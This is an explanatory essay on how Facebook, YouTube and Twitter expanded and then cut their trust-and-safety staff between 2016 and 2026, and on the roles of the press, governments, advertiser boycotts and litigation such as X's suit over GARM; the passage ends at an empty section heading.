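# The rise and retrenchment of social media trust-and-safety teams after 2016, and what it suggests for AI safety teams

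## What do trust-and-safety teams do, and who puts pressure on them?

Trust and safety is the internet industry's term for keeping abuse off an online service. People in the field write the rules for what users may post, build software to detect violations, review posts and accounts, and investigate the worst offenders. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) traces the term back to at least 1999 and names eBay among its early users. The paper draws on workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society.

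After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube added thousands of people to trust-and-safety work. They cut many of the jobs in 2022 and 2023, and more cuts followed in 2025 and 2026. Companies that develop AI models now have safety teams too, and the social media record offers some evidence on how long such teams last.

In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) identify five priority areas: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Most abuse in these areas is different from hacking. A scammer, for example, can message a pensioner without breaking into anything. Facebook's former security chief, Stamos (2026), tells his Stanford students in *An Introduction to Trust and Safety* that abusers often use products the way their designers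 intended.

Trust and safety includes content moderation, which means deciding whether posts or accounts break the rules and removing, labelling or demoting those that do. It also includes what Facebook calls integrity, the product and research staff who reduce harms such as misinformation and fake accounts, for instance by changing how the feed ranks posts. Integrity staff don't review posts, so a company can cut them without cutting its moderators, or vice versa.

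### The path of a reported post

Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021) describes its review process in some detail, so we can use a Facebook comment as an example. Suppose late one night someone in the Philippines reports a Tagalog comment as bullying.

Several people have shaped the outcome before the report arrives. A content policy team wrote the rule on bullying. Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes these writers as specialists in subjects from counterterrorism to child sexual exploitation, who consult outside experts. Engineers built the software that checked the comment when it was posted. To detect known child abuse images and terrorist propaganda, such software can compare uploads with a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes. This method can't detect a new insult, which has no match in the database. Kelley and colleagues explain that for hate and harassment,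 platforms mostly rely on classifiers (models that estimate whether a post breaks a rule) and on user complaints.

Software also reviews complaints first. Meta says that when the software can analyze a post, it decides on its own whether to act, so a report may never reach a person. Bullying is a likely exception. Meta's *How review teams work* gives it as a case where the software's assessment may be uncertain, because so much depends on how the two people know each other.

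The comment then joins a queue. Meta says its system sends the comment to a reviewer who reads Tagalog, either nearby or in another time zone, and ranks it against everything else waiting. Reviewers used to handle reports largely in the order they arrived. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the switch to software ranking, which now weighs how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. A nasty comment that a dozen people have seen presumably waits behind a viral threat.

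The reviewer is probably a contractor. In January 2022, outsourcing firms employed more than 15,000 reviewers for Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one such firm. Meta says its reviewers have a searchable copy of the rules on screen and a tool that highlights slurs by region. Summarizing earlier academic research, Blackwell gives a bleaker account of low-paid people who review hundreds of items a day, have seconds for each, and must memorize complicated rules that keep changing. The two accounts are compatible, because even a good search tool is of limited use to someone with seconds to decide.

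A reviewer who can't settle the case can escalate it to specialists in Meta's operations or content policy teams. Some rules apply only at this level. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a critical review of Meta's reporting channel for outside organizations, mentions "escalation only" policies on misinformation and harm. The channel, called Trusted Partner, is supposed to give those organizations a more direct way to reach Meta. Internews found that Meta took anywhere from a day to eight months to answer similar reports, and never answered some.

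A hard case can also expose a gap in the rule itself, and then the policy writers have to decide whether to change it. They don't decide alone. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the field's professional association, lists the others with a part in the work:

- Lawyers advise on legal risk and handle demands from the authorities.
- Data scientists measure how much prohibited material remains on the service.
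- Investigators look for networks of abusers, and would take an interest in the Tagalog comment if fifty linked accounts had posted it.
- Public policy staff deal with governments and campaign groups, and advise colleagues on what those outsiders want. This gives a government's wishes a route into the rules even where no law requires anything.

The last step is the appeal, in which a user who thinks Meta made the wrong decision can ask for another review. A very small number of cases go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that mistakes had become much harder to correct since the company cut reviewers and gave more of the work to AI. Meta replied that users can still appeal and that its newest systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely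 Broken*). Neither claim is strong evidence, because the complaint comes from unnamed staff and the figure from Meta's own tests.

Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so the contractors have been helping to automate their own jobs. In March 2026 Meta said it would reduce its reliance on outside vendors over the next few years, RTÉ reported. By June the Financial Times was reporting that Meta aimed to have AI handle more than 90 percent of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

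### Why most of the work is voluntary in the United States

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, and trust-and-safety teams don't sell any. A company's accounts show what it spends on the team's wages and vendors, but not the scams the team prevents or the advertisers it keeps from leaving. Blackwell's participants complained of chronic underinvestment in user safety. People in any department tend to want a larger budget, but these companies do have an incentive to underinvest.

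Moderation has some commercial value. *The New Governors*, a 2018 study of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube by the legal scholar Klonick, drew on interviews with former insiders and internal documents to explain why the companies moderated so elaborately when the law barely required it. It attributed their efforts to American free speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility, and the economic need to offer users a place they would want to be. That economic need is a reason to do some moderation, but a chief executive can't tell from it whether to employ five thousand people or fifteen thousand, and most of the argument since 2016 has been about how much moderation to do.

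Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 addressed a problem created by two earlier libel cases. In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a court held that an online service was not liable for a libel on its forums, partly because the company did not review what appeared there. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, another court treated a service that did screen its boards as a publisher, which could be liable. Together, the cases suggested that services were safest if they reviewed nothing. Section 230 gives platforms broad immunity from suits over what users post, whether or not they review it, and also protects them when they remove material in good faith. Klonick explains that Congress wanted to encourage platforms to remove offensive material without making them so afraid of lawsuits that they would delete lawful speech as well.

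A company can claim this immunity whether it moderates heavily or barely at all. Congress cannot easily order companies to moderate more, because the First Amendment stops the government from banning most hateful or false speech, directly or through a platform. Private companies can still remove such speech under their own rules. Some kinds of safety work do have legal backing, meaning that a company faces a penalty for failing to do them; the best-known examples are handling copyright complaints and child abuse material. Otherwise American regulation remains, in Blackwell's words, "largely deferential to corporate self-governance". The EU has gone further with its Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes large platforms assess and reduce risks.

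Some senators want to give platforms a broader duty through the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require them to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors, including sexual exploitation and eating disorders. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly before the 2026 midterm elections. He argued that companies would remove constitutionally protected material to avoid liability, a worry much like the one behind Section 230. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in mid-November senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defense bill.

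### Five sources of outside pressure

If the law doesn't require the work, someone else has to make neglect expensive. Five groups have tried.

The press can make a company's private decisions public. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan write in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* that companies long kept their internal rules and enforcement methods confidential, and that outsiders learned the details mostly from journalists, advocates and scholars. In July 2016, a livestream of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook, then returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. A story like that does little harm to a company by itself, but it gives other people a reason to act.

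Advertisers can apply the most direct pressure because they can cut a company's revenue by no longer buying ads, without a statute or a trial. They often object to something specific, such as a brand's name appearing next to an extremist video. TSPA notes that the sales staff who handle these complaints matter to safety work, even though companies don't usually count them as part of it. Advertisers have less reason to care about fraud in private messages.

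Governments can pass laws, impose fines, open investigations and summon executives to hearings. Officials can also informally pressure a company to change what speech it allows, a practice known as jawboning. Governments can use their power to discourage moderation as well as to demand it. In 2025 the US State Department announced that it would deny visas to foreigners who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or trust and safety. A federal court has since ruled against the policy, Masnick wrote in July 2026 in his *trust & safety* posts on the blog Techdirt.

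Courts can award damages, order a company to change its conduct, and force it to hand over internal documents. Many suits over users' posts fail because of Section 230, so plaintiffs have increasingly challenged the product's design instead. Courts can also restrain the other sources of pressure, as in the visa case.

Former staff know which proposals executives turned down, and sometimes have the documents. Nondisclosure agreements keep many of them quiet, though Blackwell doubts that companies could enforce all of the terms. Former staff can't fine a company themselves, and normally need a reporter, a legislator or a court to act on what they know. One leak may therefore lead to several kinds of pressure within weeks, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one made the company act.

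### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- November 2016: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election. Within a year Facebook, Twitter and Google testify to Congress about Russian influence operations on their services.
- March 2018: Newspapers report that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.
- July 2019: The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announces a $5 billion penalty and a new privacy order against Facebook.
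- July 2020: More than a thousand advertisers join a boycott of Facebook over hate speech.
- January 2021: Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspend Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol.
- October 2021: Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testifies to the Senate after leaking internal documents.
- October 2022: Elon Musk buys Twitter and soon cuts its workforce in half.
- November 2022: The DSA enters into force.
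- January 2025: Meta announces an end to third-party fact-checking in the United States and a large reduction in automated detection.
- March 2026: Meta (2026) announces that more advanced AI systems will transform how it enforces its rules.
- July 2026: TikTok cuts trust-and-safety jobs for the second year running, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
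- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress. By 1 December, incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of technology companies, report Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

These dates alone don't establish cause and effect, because advertising revenue, moderation software and the ownership of Twitter all changed over the same decade, and any of them could have changed headcount without outside pressure. The question is whether the companies hired when outsiders made abuse bad for business, and cut staff when that pressure eased.

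## How did Facebook, Twitter and YouTube build up safety staff after 2016?

Facebook had begun hiring more reviewers before it disclosed any Russian election ads. In May 2017, after people had broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook Live, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500 over the next year. The following month Germany's parliament passed the NetzDG, a law that required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million for failing to handle complaints properly. The US election scandal therefore explains only part of the build-up, though it led to the largest promises.

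### The Russian ads and the autumn 2017 hearings

During the 2016 campaign, Facebook's security team was looking for Russian hackers. In *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), the company's general counsel told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the team had caught accounts it attributed to APT28, a group that the US government ties to Russian military intelligence. After the election, the team studied how fake accounts spread divisive material, and it published a white paper on the subject in April 2017. Stretch said Facebook began to investigate its ads after learning from "press accounts and statements by congressional leaders" that Russians might have exploited its ad tools.

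Facebook's investigators found that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization in St. Petersburg, had spent about $100,000 on more than 3,000 ads between June 2015 and August 2017. About 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of them. Facebook estimated that the agency's unpaid posts may have reached 126 million people, although they made up only about one in 23,000 items in the News Feed. The political damage was large, even though the ad money was trivial to Facebook, which took in $10.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2017 alone (Facebook, 2017).

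Facebook disclosed the purchases gradually over two months. PYMNTS's *U.S. Senators Grill Facebook Over Election Ads*, citing Reuters, reports that Democrats and Republicans on a Senate subcommittee then questioned Stretch for almost two hours, and that he conceded there were "signals we missed".

In written testimony, Stretch responded directly to the scandal by promising that Facebook would add more than 1,000 people to review ads over the next year. The Independent reported that Facebook also told senators it would have 20,000 people working on safety and security by the end of 2018, twice as many as it had then. The total included contractors. Zuckerberg gave investors the same target on Meta's Q3 2017 earnings call, and added, "I am dead serious about this." VentureBeat (2017) reported that he wanted the spending to cover hate speech, bullying and fake news as well as elections.

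At the time, members of Congress were proposing a law on online political ads, the Honest Ads Act. Stretch told them that Facebook welcomed the discussion but wasn't waiting for legislation. Congress still hadn't passed the bill the following September, when Facebook told senators that it supported it. A company that acts first can make a law look less urgent. That may have been part of Facebook's motive for hiring, but it can't have been all of it, because most of the new staff would have nothing to do with political ads. Zuckerberg warned investors that the spending would hurt profits, but he also argued to them, according to CBS News, that it was good for business because users don't want fake news, hate speech or bullying.

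### YouTube's target and Twitter's missing numbers

YouTube made its promise a month later, after widespread criticism for hosting child abuse videos and other violent material (Levin, 2017, *Google to hire thousands of moderators after outcry over YouTube abuse videos*). Advertisers had also withdrawn from YouTube earlier that year after finding their ads beside objectionable videos. Hill (2019), in *Empire and the megamachine*, compares this boycott with the Senate hearings and finds that social media companies responded to both with more moderators and more machine learning.

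In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, set a goal of having over 10,000 people "across Google" working in 2018 on content that might break the rules. Some publications reported this as 10,000 new hires. Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* corrected them, pointing out that Wojcicki hadn't said how many people already did the work or how many would transfer from other jobs. The size of the increase is therefore unknown. Wojcicki also didn't say that all 10,000 would be reviewers, and her wording could include engineers and policy writers.

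Wojcicki wrote that software flagged 98 percent of the videos that YouTube removed for violent extremism, and that staff had helped train it by reviewing nearly two million videos by hand since June. *Why Thousands of Human Moderators Won't Fix Toxic Content on Social Media* (Lev-Ram, 2018) reported that in March 2018 YouTube limited moderators to four hours of video a day to protect their mental health. The limit also meant that YouTube needed more moderators to watch the same amount of video.

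The growth of Twitter's safety staff is the hardest to trace. Twitter had a site integrity team that dealt with bots and coordinated manipulation, and in March 2018 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, publicly committed the company to improving the "health" of conversation on the service. But Twitter set no public hiring target against which it could be judged, and it wouldn't tell Lev-Ram how many moderators it had hired or planned to hire. A spokeswoman said that it had invested "significant resources" in people and machine learning.

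### Facebook passes its target

Zuckerberg testified to Congress for the first time in April 2018, weeks after newspapers broke the Cambridge Analytica story. He answered questions for nearly ten hours over two days, according to an AFP account in SecurityWeek, and again promised to have 20,000 safety staff by the end of the year. He had announced that target more than four months before the story broke, so the scandal can't have caused it.

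The hearings brought out some staffing numbers. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook had a counterterrorism team of 200 that could work in 30 languages. Digital Trends reported that the company had around 15,000 human reviewers, but that is probably a misreading, because Lev-Ram had counted 7,500 moderators a few weeks earlier and Facebook was still giving that figure in July. The 15,000 were more likely the whole safety and security workforce, halfway to the target.

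Senators also asked Zuckerberg about Myanmar, where the army had driven out some 700,000 Rohingya Muslims. UN investigators had said that Facebook helped to spread hatred against them. Zuckerberg promised dozens more reviewers who could read Burmese. By September Facebook had removed more than 50 pages and accounts in Myanmar, some of which posed as independent news while pushing the military's messages. In *Testimony of Sheryl Sandberg* (2018), the company's chief operating officer also described a policy, then being introduced, that let staff remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. A few dozen reviewers were a tiny share of the 20,000 total, but they mattered more for Myanmar than the rest of the increase because they could read the posts.

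Sandberg told the senators that Facebook had more than doubled its safety and security staff, to over 20,000. It had met the target almost four months early.

Germany's law had been in full effect since January. It was the only one of these triggers that threatened a company with a fine for doing the work badly. It also made it easier to predict where Facebook would hire. The company could respond to a Washington hearing by hiring people anywhere, but it needed people who read German to review German complaints. Facebook did have review sites in Germany, and Silver's *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* includes photographs of reviewers at one in Essen. But the company doesn't break down its totals by country, so the number of jobs the law created is unknown.

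In July 2018 Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, reported that the company had 7,500 reviewers. An update to her post on 4 December put the safety and security teams at over 30,000 people, about half of them reviewers. By those figures, Facebook had doubled its reviewers in about four months and added some 10,000 people overall since Sandberg's testimony in September. This is possible, because outsourcing firms can recruit quickly. Facebook may also have started counting people it had left out before.

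The next large shock was the Christchurch attack in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and streamed part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook responded by barring people who had broken certain rules from using Live. In May, Facebook, Google and Twitter joined the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and companies against terrorist content online. Facebook's published total of safety staff was over 30,000 in February, when Facebook (2019) described reviewers working from 20 offices around the world. It had risen to over 35,000 in October. The attack clearly changed the rules for live video, but there isn't good evidence that it increased hiring. The FTC announced its privacy order in the same period, and Facebook was also preparing for the 2020 election.

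### Did Facebook start from 10,000 in 2016 or in 2017?

In September 2021 Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on the work since 2016 (*Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly*, 2021). The Wall Street Journal had begun a series of stories based on leaked internal documents days earlier. Wagner (2021) reports in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* that the 40,000 included outside contractors, and also gives the October 2019 figure.

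| When Facebook gave the figure | Safety and security staff | What had happened shortly before | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2017 | About 10,000 | Senate hearings on Russian ads | Meta's earnings call |
| April 2018 | About 15,000 (probably the whole workforce) | Cambridge Analytica | Digital Trends |
| September 2018 | Over 20,000 | UN investigators' report on Myanmar | Sandberg |
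| December 2018 | Over 30,000 | US midterm elections | Silver |
| October 2019 | Over 35,000 | Christchurch attack; FTC order | Wagner |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | Wall Street Journal stories | Facebook |

Sources disagree about when the count was 10,000. Facebook (2021) dated it to 2016 in a publicity graphic, and Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* compares the 40,000 with 10,000 "five years ago". But Zuckerberg told investors in November 2017 that Facebook "already" had about 10,000. If both dates are right, Facebook added almost nobody in the year after the election.

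The 2017 date is more credible. Zuckerberg gave his figure at the time, while the company made the graphic years later to show how much it had improved. The reviewer numbers also don't fit 2016 well. Facebook had only 4,500 reviewers in May 2017, so it would have needed at least 5,500 other safety staff to reach 10,000 in 2016. Lev-Ram's March 2018 figures leave only 2,500 non-moderators in the 10,000, so Facebook would have had to lose more than half of those other staff during a public scandal. This assumes that Facebook counted reviewers consistently. The 2016 total was probably below 10,000, but it is unclear by how much. If the 2017 date is right, the increase to 40,000 took about four years instead of five.

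Some of that growth would have happened without any scandal. AdExchanger put Facebook's total headcount at 23,165 in the autumn of 2017, up 47 percent in a year, and a company growing that fast needs more people to watch over its service. The $13 billion cost also looks smaller next to Facebook's revenue, since ad sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2017 would have brought in that much in about four months. The workforce was also small for the size of the service. Lev-Ram calculated that even 20,000 people would mean roughly one for every 100,000 accounts.

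### How safety staff used a crisis

A scandal gave Facebook's safety staff new arguments. The security team published its white paper on fake accounts in April 2017, but the company didn't promise to have 20,000 people working on safety and security until that autumn, after the story about Russian-bought ads broke and senators began asking questions.

The same scandal helped staff launch products that inconvenienced paying customers. From May 2018, anyone who wanted to run a political ad in the United States had to upload an identity document and wait for Facebook to mail a code to a US address. Facebook would probably have rejected such a requirement in 2015. It also opened a public archive of these ads, which showed who had paid for them.

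By 2021 Facebook said that its safety staff no longer had to wait for something to go wrong. It had placed them inside product teams, and new products had to pass an "Integrity Review" for likely abuses before launch. This could help more than hiring extra reviewers, because a product is easier to change before a billion people use it. How much it helped would depend on whether safety staff could overrule the rest of the product team when a review found a problem.

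The Wall Street Journal reported the clearest case of Facebook putting growth ahead of safety, based on documents leaked in 2021. Facebook's ranking software boosted posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare, and integrity staff had found that false content benefited. In the spring of 2020, with a pandemic under way and an election coming, the company removed the boost for posts about civic and health matters. It was also making similar changes in a few countries at risk of violence, including Myanmar and Ethiopia. Staff then proposed removing the boost for other subjects. Zuckerberg didn't want to do so if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of activity such as comments and reshares, and the boost stayed in place for those subjects.

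Political risk could also stop a proposal. In The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy*, a former employee describes a plan to keep Facebook from running ads that might suppress voting. Engineers and program managers across the company supported it. The author says that it would probably have affected more content from candidates on the right, including Trump, and that Zuckerberg knew this would be politically damaging. He decided that Facebook wouldn't fact-check candidates, even in paid ads. This account comes from someone on the losing side of the argument, but Zuckerberg did publicly announce and defend the policy on candidates.

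BuzzFeed News had more evidence, from internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees. It reported that the policy team under Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, had obstructed moderation decisions and held up product launches. In one case Zuckerberg wanted a "more nuanced policy" than his staff did. Two former employees said the knock-on effects delayed the removal of militant groups such as the Oath Keepers, some of whose members later took part in the attack on the Capitol. *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes a researcher who quit in August 2020 and warned on Facebook's internal message board that managers had stifled well-researched proposals, "often based on fears of public and policy stakeholder responses".

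Fear of politicians helped safety teams grow in 2017, but by 2020 it was also a reason for managers to reject the teams' proposals. Hiring more reviewers carried little political risk, since both parties could approve of it in general. A rule or ranking change that affected one party more than the other was much harder to get approved.

### The rise and break-up of Civic Integrity

Facebook's Civic Integrity team faced these competing pressures more than most teams did. It grew out of the company's work on civic engagement, which produced features such as Election Day reminders and voter registration links. After the 2016 election, the work shifted from getting people to vote toward stopping others from deceiving them, though the team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, still had the title product manager for civic engagement in January 2018. The team became a center of expertise on elections, politicians'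 posts and countries where Facebook could make violence worse.

The 2020 US election was Facebook's largest test, and the company introduced dozens of measures during the election season to suppress hateful and deceptive content. Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that Facebook had banned more than 890 "militarized social movements" since expanding its rules in 2020.

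After the vote, Facebook rolled back many of the temporary measures, according to reporting reproduced by Nieman Lab. It had banned the original Stop the Steal group, whose members claimed that Democrats had stolen the election, but dozens of imitators grew quickly. Rosen replied that the temporary measures were a small part of a strategy designed to last until the inauguration, and that responsibility for the attack on the Capitol lay with those who broke the law. His reply doesn't answer the complaint that Facebook relaxed particular measures too early, though he may be right about the strategy as a whole.

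In December 2020 Facebook broke up the team. Alex Heath reported in The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* that the team's roughly 300 members would join a larger organization, Central Integrity, under Rosen. He also reported that Chakrabarti was expected to look for a new role after taking leave. Former employees quoted by Nieman Lab said that managers had tired of the team's criticism of the company. Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team, told TIME that the decision "really felt like a betrayal" of people who had sacrificed a great deal to keep the election safe.

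Rosen told TIME that Facebook hadn't disbanded the team but had integrated its staff into a larger one, so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems such as health misinformation. This is a reasonable way to run a company, and the staff kept their jobs. But they no longer had a leader focused only on civic harm, or a group large enough to press its own case against the policy team. The former employees' claim about motive is harder to check. They have reason to be angry, though their claim is consistent with what the researcher who quit in August had described.

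Facebook's reported total of safety staff rose by about 5,000 between October 2019 and September 2021, despite the break-up of Civic Integrity. A company that reports one total for all its safety staff can dissolve a team and still show growth. By 2022 only about 60 people were working mainly on elections, according to a report quoted by Election Law Blog, compared with an election team of more than 300 in 2020. Those 300 came from across the company, so they weren't necessarily the same people as Civic Integrity, and some of them still spent part of their time on elections in 2022. Zuckerberg had met regularly with the 2020 team, but by 2022 he had left the meetings to another executive.

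## How much leverage did advertisers have?

Hill reports that the big social media companies got more than 85 percent of their revenue from advertisers in the late 2010s. Complaints from advertisers should therefore have worried them more than complaints from senators. How much a company actually worried depended on how much of its revenue came from large brands and on who was running it.

Advertisers use the term "brand safety" to mean keeping their ads away from material that might put off customers. Software places most online ads, and a company usually pays to reach a kind of person rather than to appear beside a particular video, so its marketing staff may learn from a newspaper that their ad ran before an extremist's sermon. They can pause the campaign that afternoon. The platform's sales staff then lose bookings and take the complaint to executives, who announce a new rule, a new tool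 or more hiring to bring the brand back. Hill contrasts this with the slower route open to elected representatives.

But advertisers usually want something narrower than a safe service. YouTube can satisfy a soap manufacturer by taking the ads off a hateful video and leaving the video up.

Small advertisers further weaken the threat of a boycott. Facebook had more than eight million advertisers in 2020, most of them small businesses, and it sells ad space by auction. If Unilever stops bidding, the next-highest bidder gets the space at a somewhat lower price, so Facebook loses only the difference in price, rather than Unilever's whole budget. The lower price may also attract new buyers. Small businesses that find customers through Facebook have little reason to join a boycott, since reporters are unlikely to write about what appears next to their ads.

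### YouTube in 2017

In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremists' YouTube videos. By late March the British government, AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson had stopped buying ads there. Procter & Gamble, one of the world's largest advertisers, also stopped.

Analysts at Nomura Instinet estimated that the YouTube boycott could cost Google $750 million in 2017. Alphabet, Google's parent company, later disclosed that YouTube had earned about $8.2 billion from ads that year and $11.2 billion in 2018. YouTube might have grown faster without the boycott, but the damage was temporary.

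Google made concessions quickly anyway. In March it promised new controls for advertisers and more staff to review videos. In April YouTube stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. Later that year, Mars, Adidas and other brands paused their ads over videos of children that attracted predatory comments. Less than two weeks later, Wojcicki set her goal of 10,000 people working on harmful content. In January 2018 YouTube replaced the 10,000-view rule with a stricter requirement of 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year.

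In 2025, YouTube still applied the subscriber rule to channels that wanted a share of ad revenue. The staffing goal is harder to judge without a starting figure. Some people who had done nothing wrong also lost money. Hill notes that the boycott particularly affected the ad income of educational and LGBTQ videos.

Procter & Gamble resumed advertising on YouTube in spring 2018, but only on a list of fewer than 10,000 channels. That protected its brand whether or not YouTube had become safer. In February 2019, Disney and Nestlé paused their ads, again over comments on videos of children. AT&T left for a second time, a month after returning. YouTube then switched off comments on most videos featuring minors.

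### Facebook in July 2020

Civil rights groups, including the NAACP and the Anti-Defamation League, organized the Stop Hate for Profit boycott of Facebook. They asked companies to buy no Facebook ads in July 2020, and more than a thousand agreed. When Unilever announced on 26 June that it would stop advertising on Facebook, Facebook's shares fell about 8 percent, cutting its market value by some $56 billion.

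The July 2020 advertiser boycott put only a small part of Facebook's revenue at risk. Facebook told investors that its 100 largest advertisers had supplied 16 percent of its revenue in the second quarter. Its ad sales that quarter were $18.3 billion, so if all 100 had left for the month and nobody had replaced them, Facebook would have lost about $1 billion. Most of them stayed. Facebook reported that revenue grew in the first three weeks of July at about the same rate as in the previous quarter, and third-quarter ad sales rose 22 percent from a year earlier, helped by the pandemic's boost to online shopping.

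Facebook still made some concessions to the organizers. On the day of Unilever's announcement, Zuckerberg said the company would ban ads that portrayed people of a particular race or nationality as a threat to others, and would label posts that broke its rules but were left up because they were newsworthy. The company later agreed to an outside audit of its brand-safety controls and hired a vice president for civil rights. *Networked Platform Governance* (Caplan, 2023) quotes the organizers calling Facebook's commitments "spin", and the head of the NAACP complaining that a meeting with executives had produced "no actionable steps".

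Pressures other than the boycott may have contributed to these changes. Facebook employees had walked out in June over Zuckerberg's handling of Trump's posts about the George Floyd protests, and the company was about to publish a critical civil rights audit. But the company, now Meta, did not loosen its stricter hate speech rules until January 2025, four and a half years after most of the advertisers had returned.

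### Twitter after October 2022

Twitter was much more exposed to pressure from advertisers than Facebook was. It sold about $4.5 billion of ads in 2021, nearly 90% of its revenue, and depended more on large brands.

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, and General Motors paused its ads the next day. Within days Interpublic, one of the largest advertising agency groups, advised its clients to pause too. On 4 November Musk laid off about half the staff, including many who worked on trust and safety. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC and Eight States Settle With Ad Agencies Over Alleged Boycotts* (2026) attributes the advertisers' pauses partly to concerns about content moderation. By July 2023, Musk said, ad revenue had fallen by about half. Based on 2021 revenue, that is a loss of more than $2 billion a year, far more than was at stake in either of the other boycotts.

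Advertisers got very little from putting pressure on Twitter. The day after Musk took over, he promised a content moderation council and said he would make no major decisions about restoring accounts before it met. He restored Trump's account about three weeks later without convening the council. Twitter added tools that let companies keep their ads away from chosen words, but these didn't replace the moderation it had cut. According to Social Media Today's *X loses lawsuit alleging advertisers’ boycott was politically motivated*, Musk refused to give advertisers the brand-safety assurances they wanted and publicly swore at them, and X was still struggling to win back their trust in 2026.

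Musk cut Twitter's safety staff while advertiser pressure was rising, which doesn't fit the theory that companies make such cuts once outside pressure eases. The cuts caused some of that pressure by driving some advertisers away, but General Motors and Interpublic acted before the layoffs, and Musk didn't rebuild the teams as revenue fell. Losing advertisers may have encouraged further cuts, since Twitter had less money and had to pay interest on the debt from the purchase.

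The theory also has to assume at least that the person in charge wants to avoid the loss. Musk wanted looser moderation and was prepared to lose money over it. He had taken Twitter private, so he didn't have to worry about a falling share price, but control of the company can't be the whole explanation. Zuckerberg also had enough votes to ignore other shareholders, and he still made concessions to a boycott that cost Facebook very little.

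### The legal attack on coordinated boycotts

Advertisers have more leverage if they act together. A car company that is the only one to leave a platform may lose potential customers to its competitors, a risk it avoids if they leave too. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. The WFA's members account for roughly 90 percent of the world's advertising spending, according to a statement by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson in the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

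In July 2024 staff of the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published *GARM's Harm* as part of a wider campaign against content moderation. The report concluded that GARM had organized the industry's most powerful companies to cut off revenue to people whose views they disliked. It alleged, for example, that GARM had tried to drive advertisers away from the podcaster Joe Rogan. That month X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had rejoined GARM.

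In August X sued the WFA and several advertisers, alleging that they had illegally agreed to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. Within days the WFA closed GARM, saying the allegations misrepresented its purpose and had "significantly drained its resources and finances". No court had found that GARM broke the law.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case 19 months later, in March 2026, because X had failed to show the kind of harm that antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). To win an antitrust case, a company has to show that it lost business because competition was harmed. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson Foods in the case, quotes Boyle's finding that X had complained only that "its customers collectively chose X’s competitors over X". The same federal district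 court in Texas dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, which could file again.

X appealed. In July 2026 it settled with the WFA, which said it wouldn't revive GARM or create a similar program, according to CNA's *X, World Federation of Advertisers settle litigation over GARM dispute*. X hadn't won that commitment in court. It continued its case against the brands, and in August told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, that Boyle had "asked the wrong questions", as Koenig (2026) reports in *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ. To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting X the following week. The brands replied that X had simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Perlman (2026), in *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The appeal was still open when Perlman wrote on 4 November.

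### The FTC's conditions on advertising agencies

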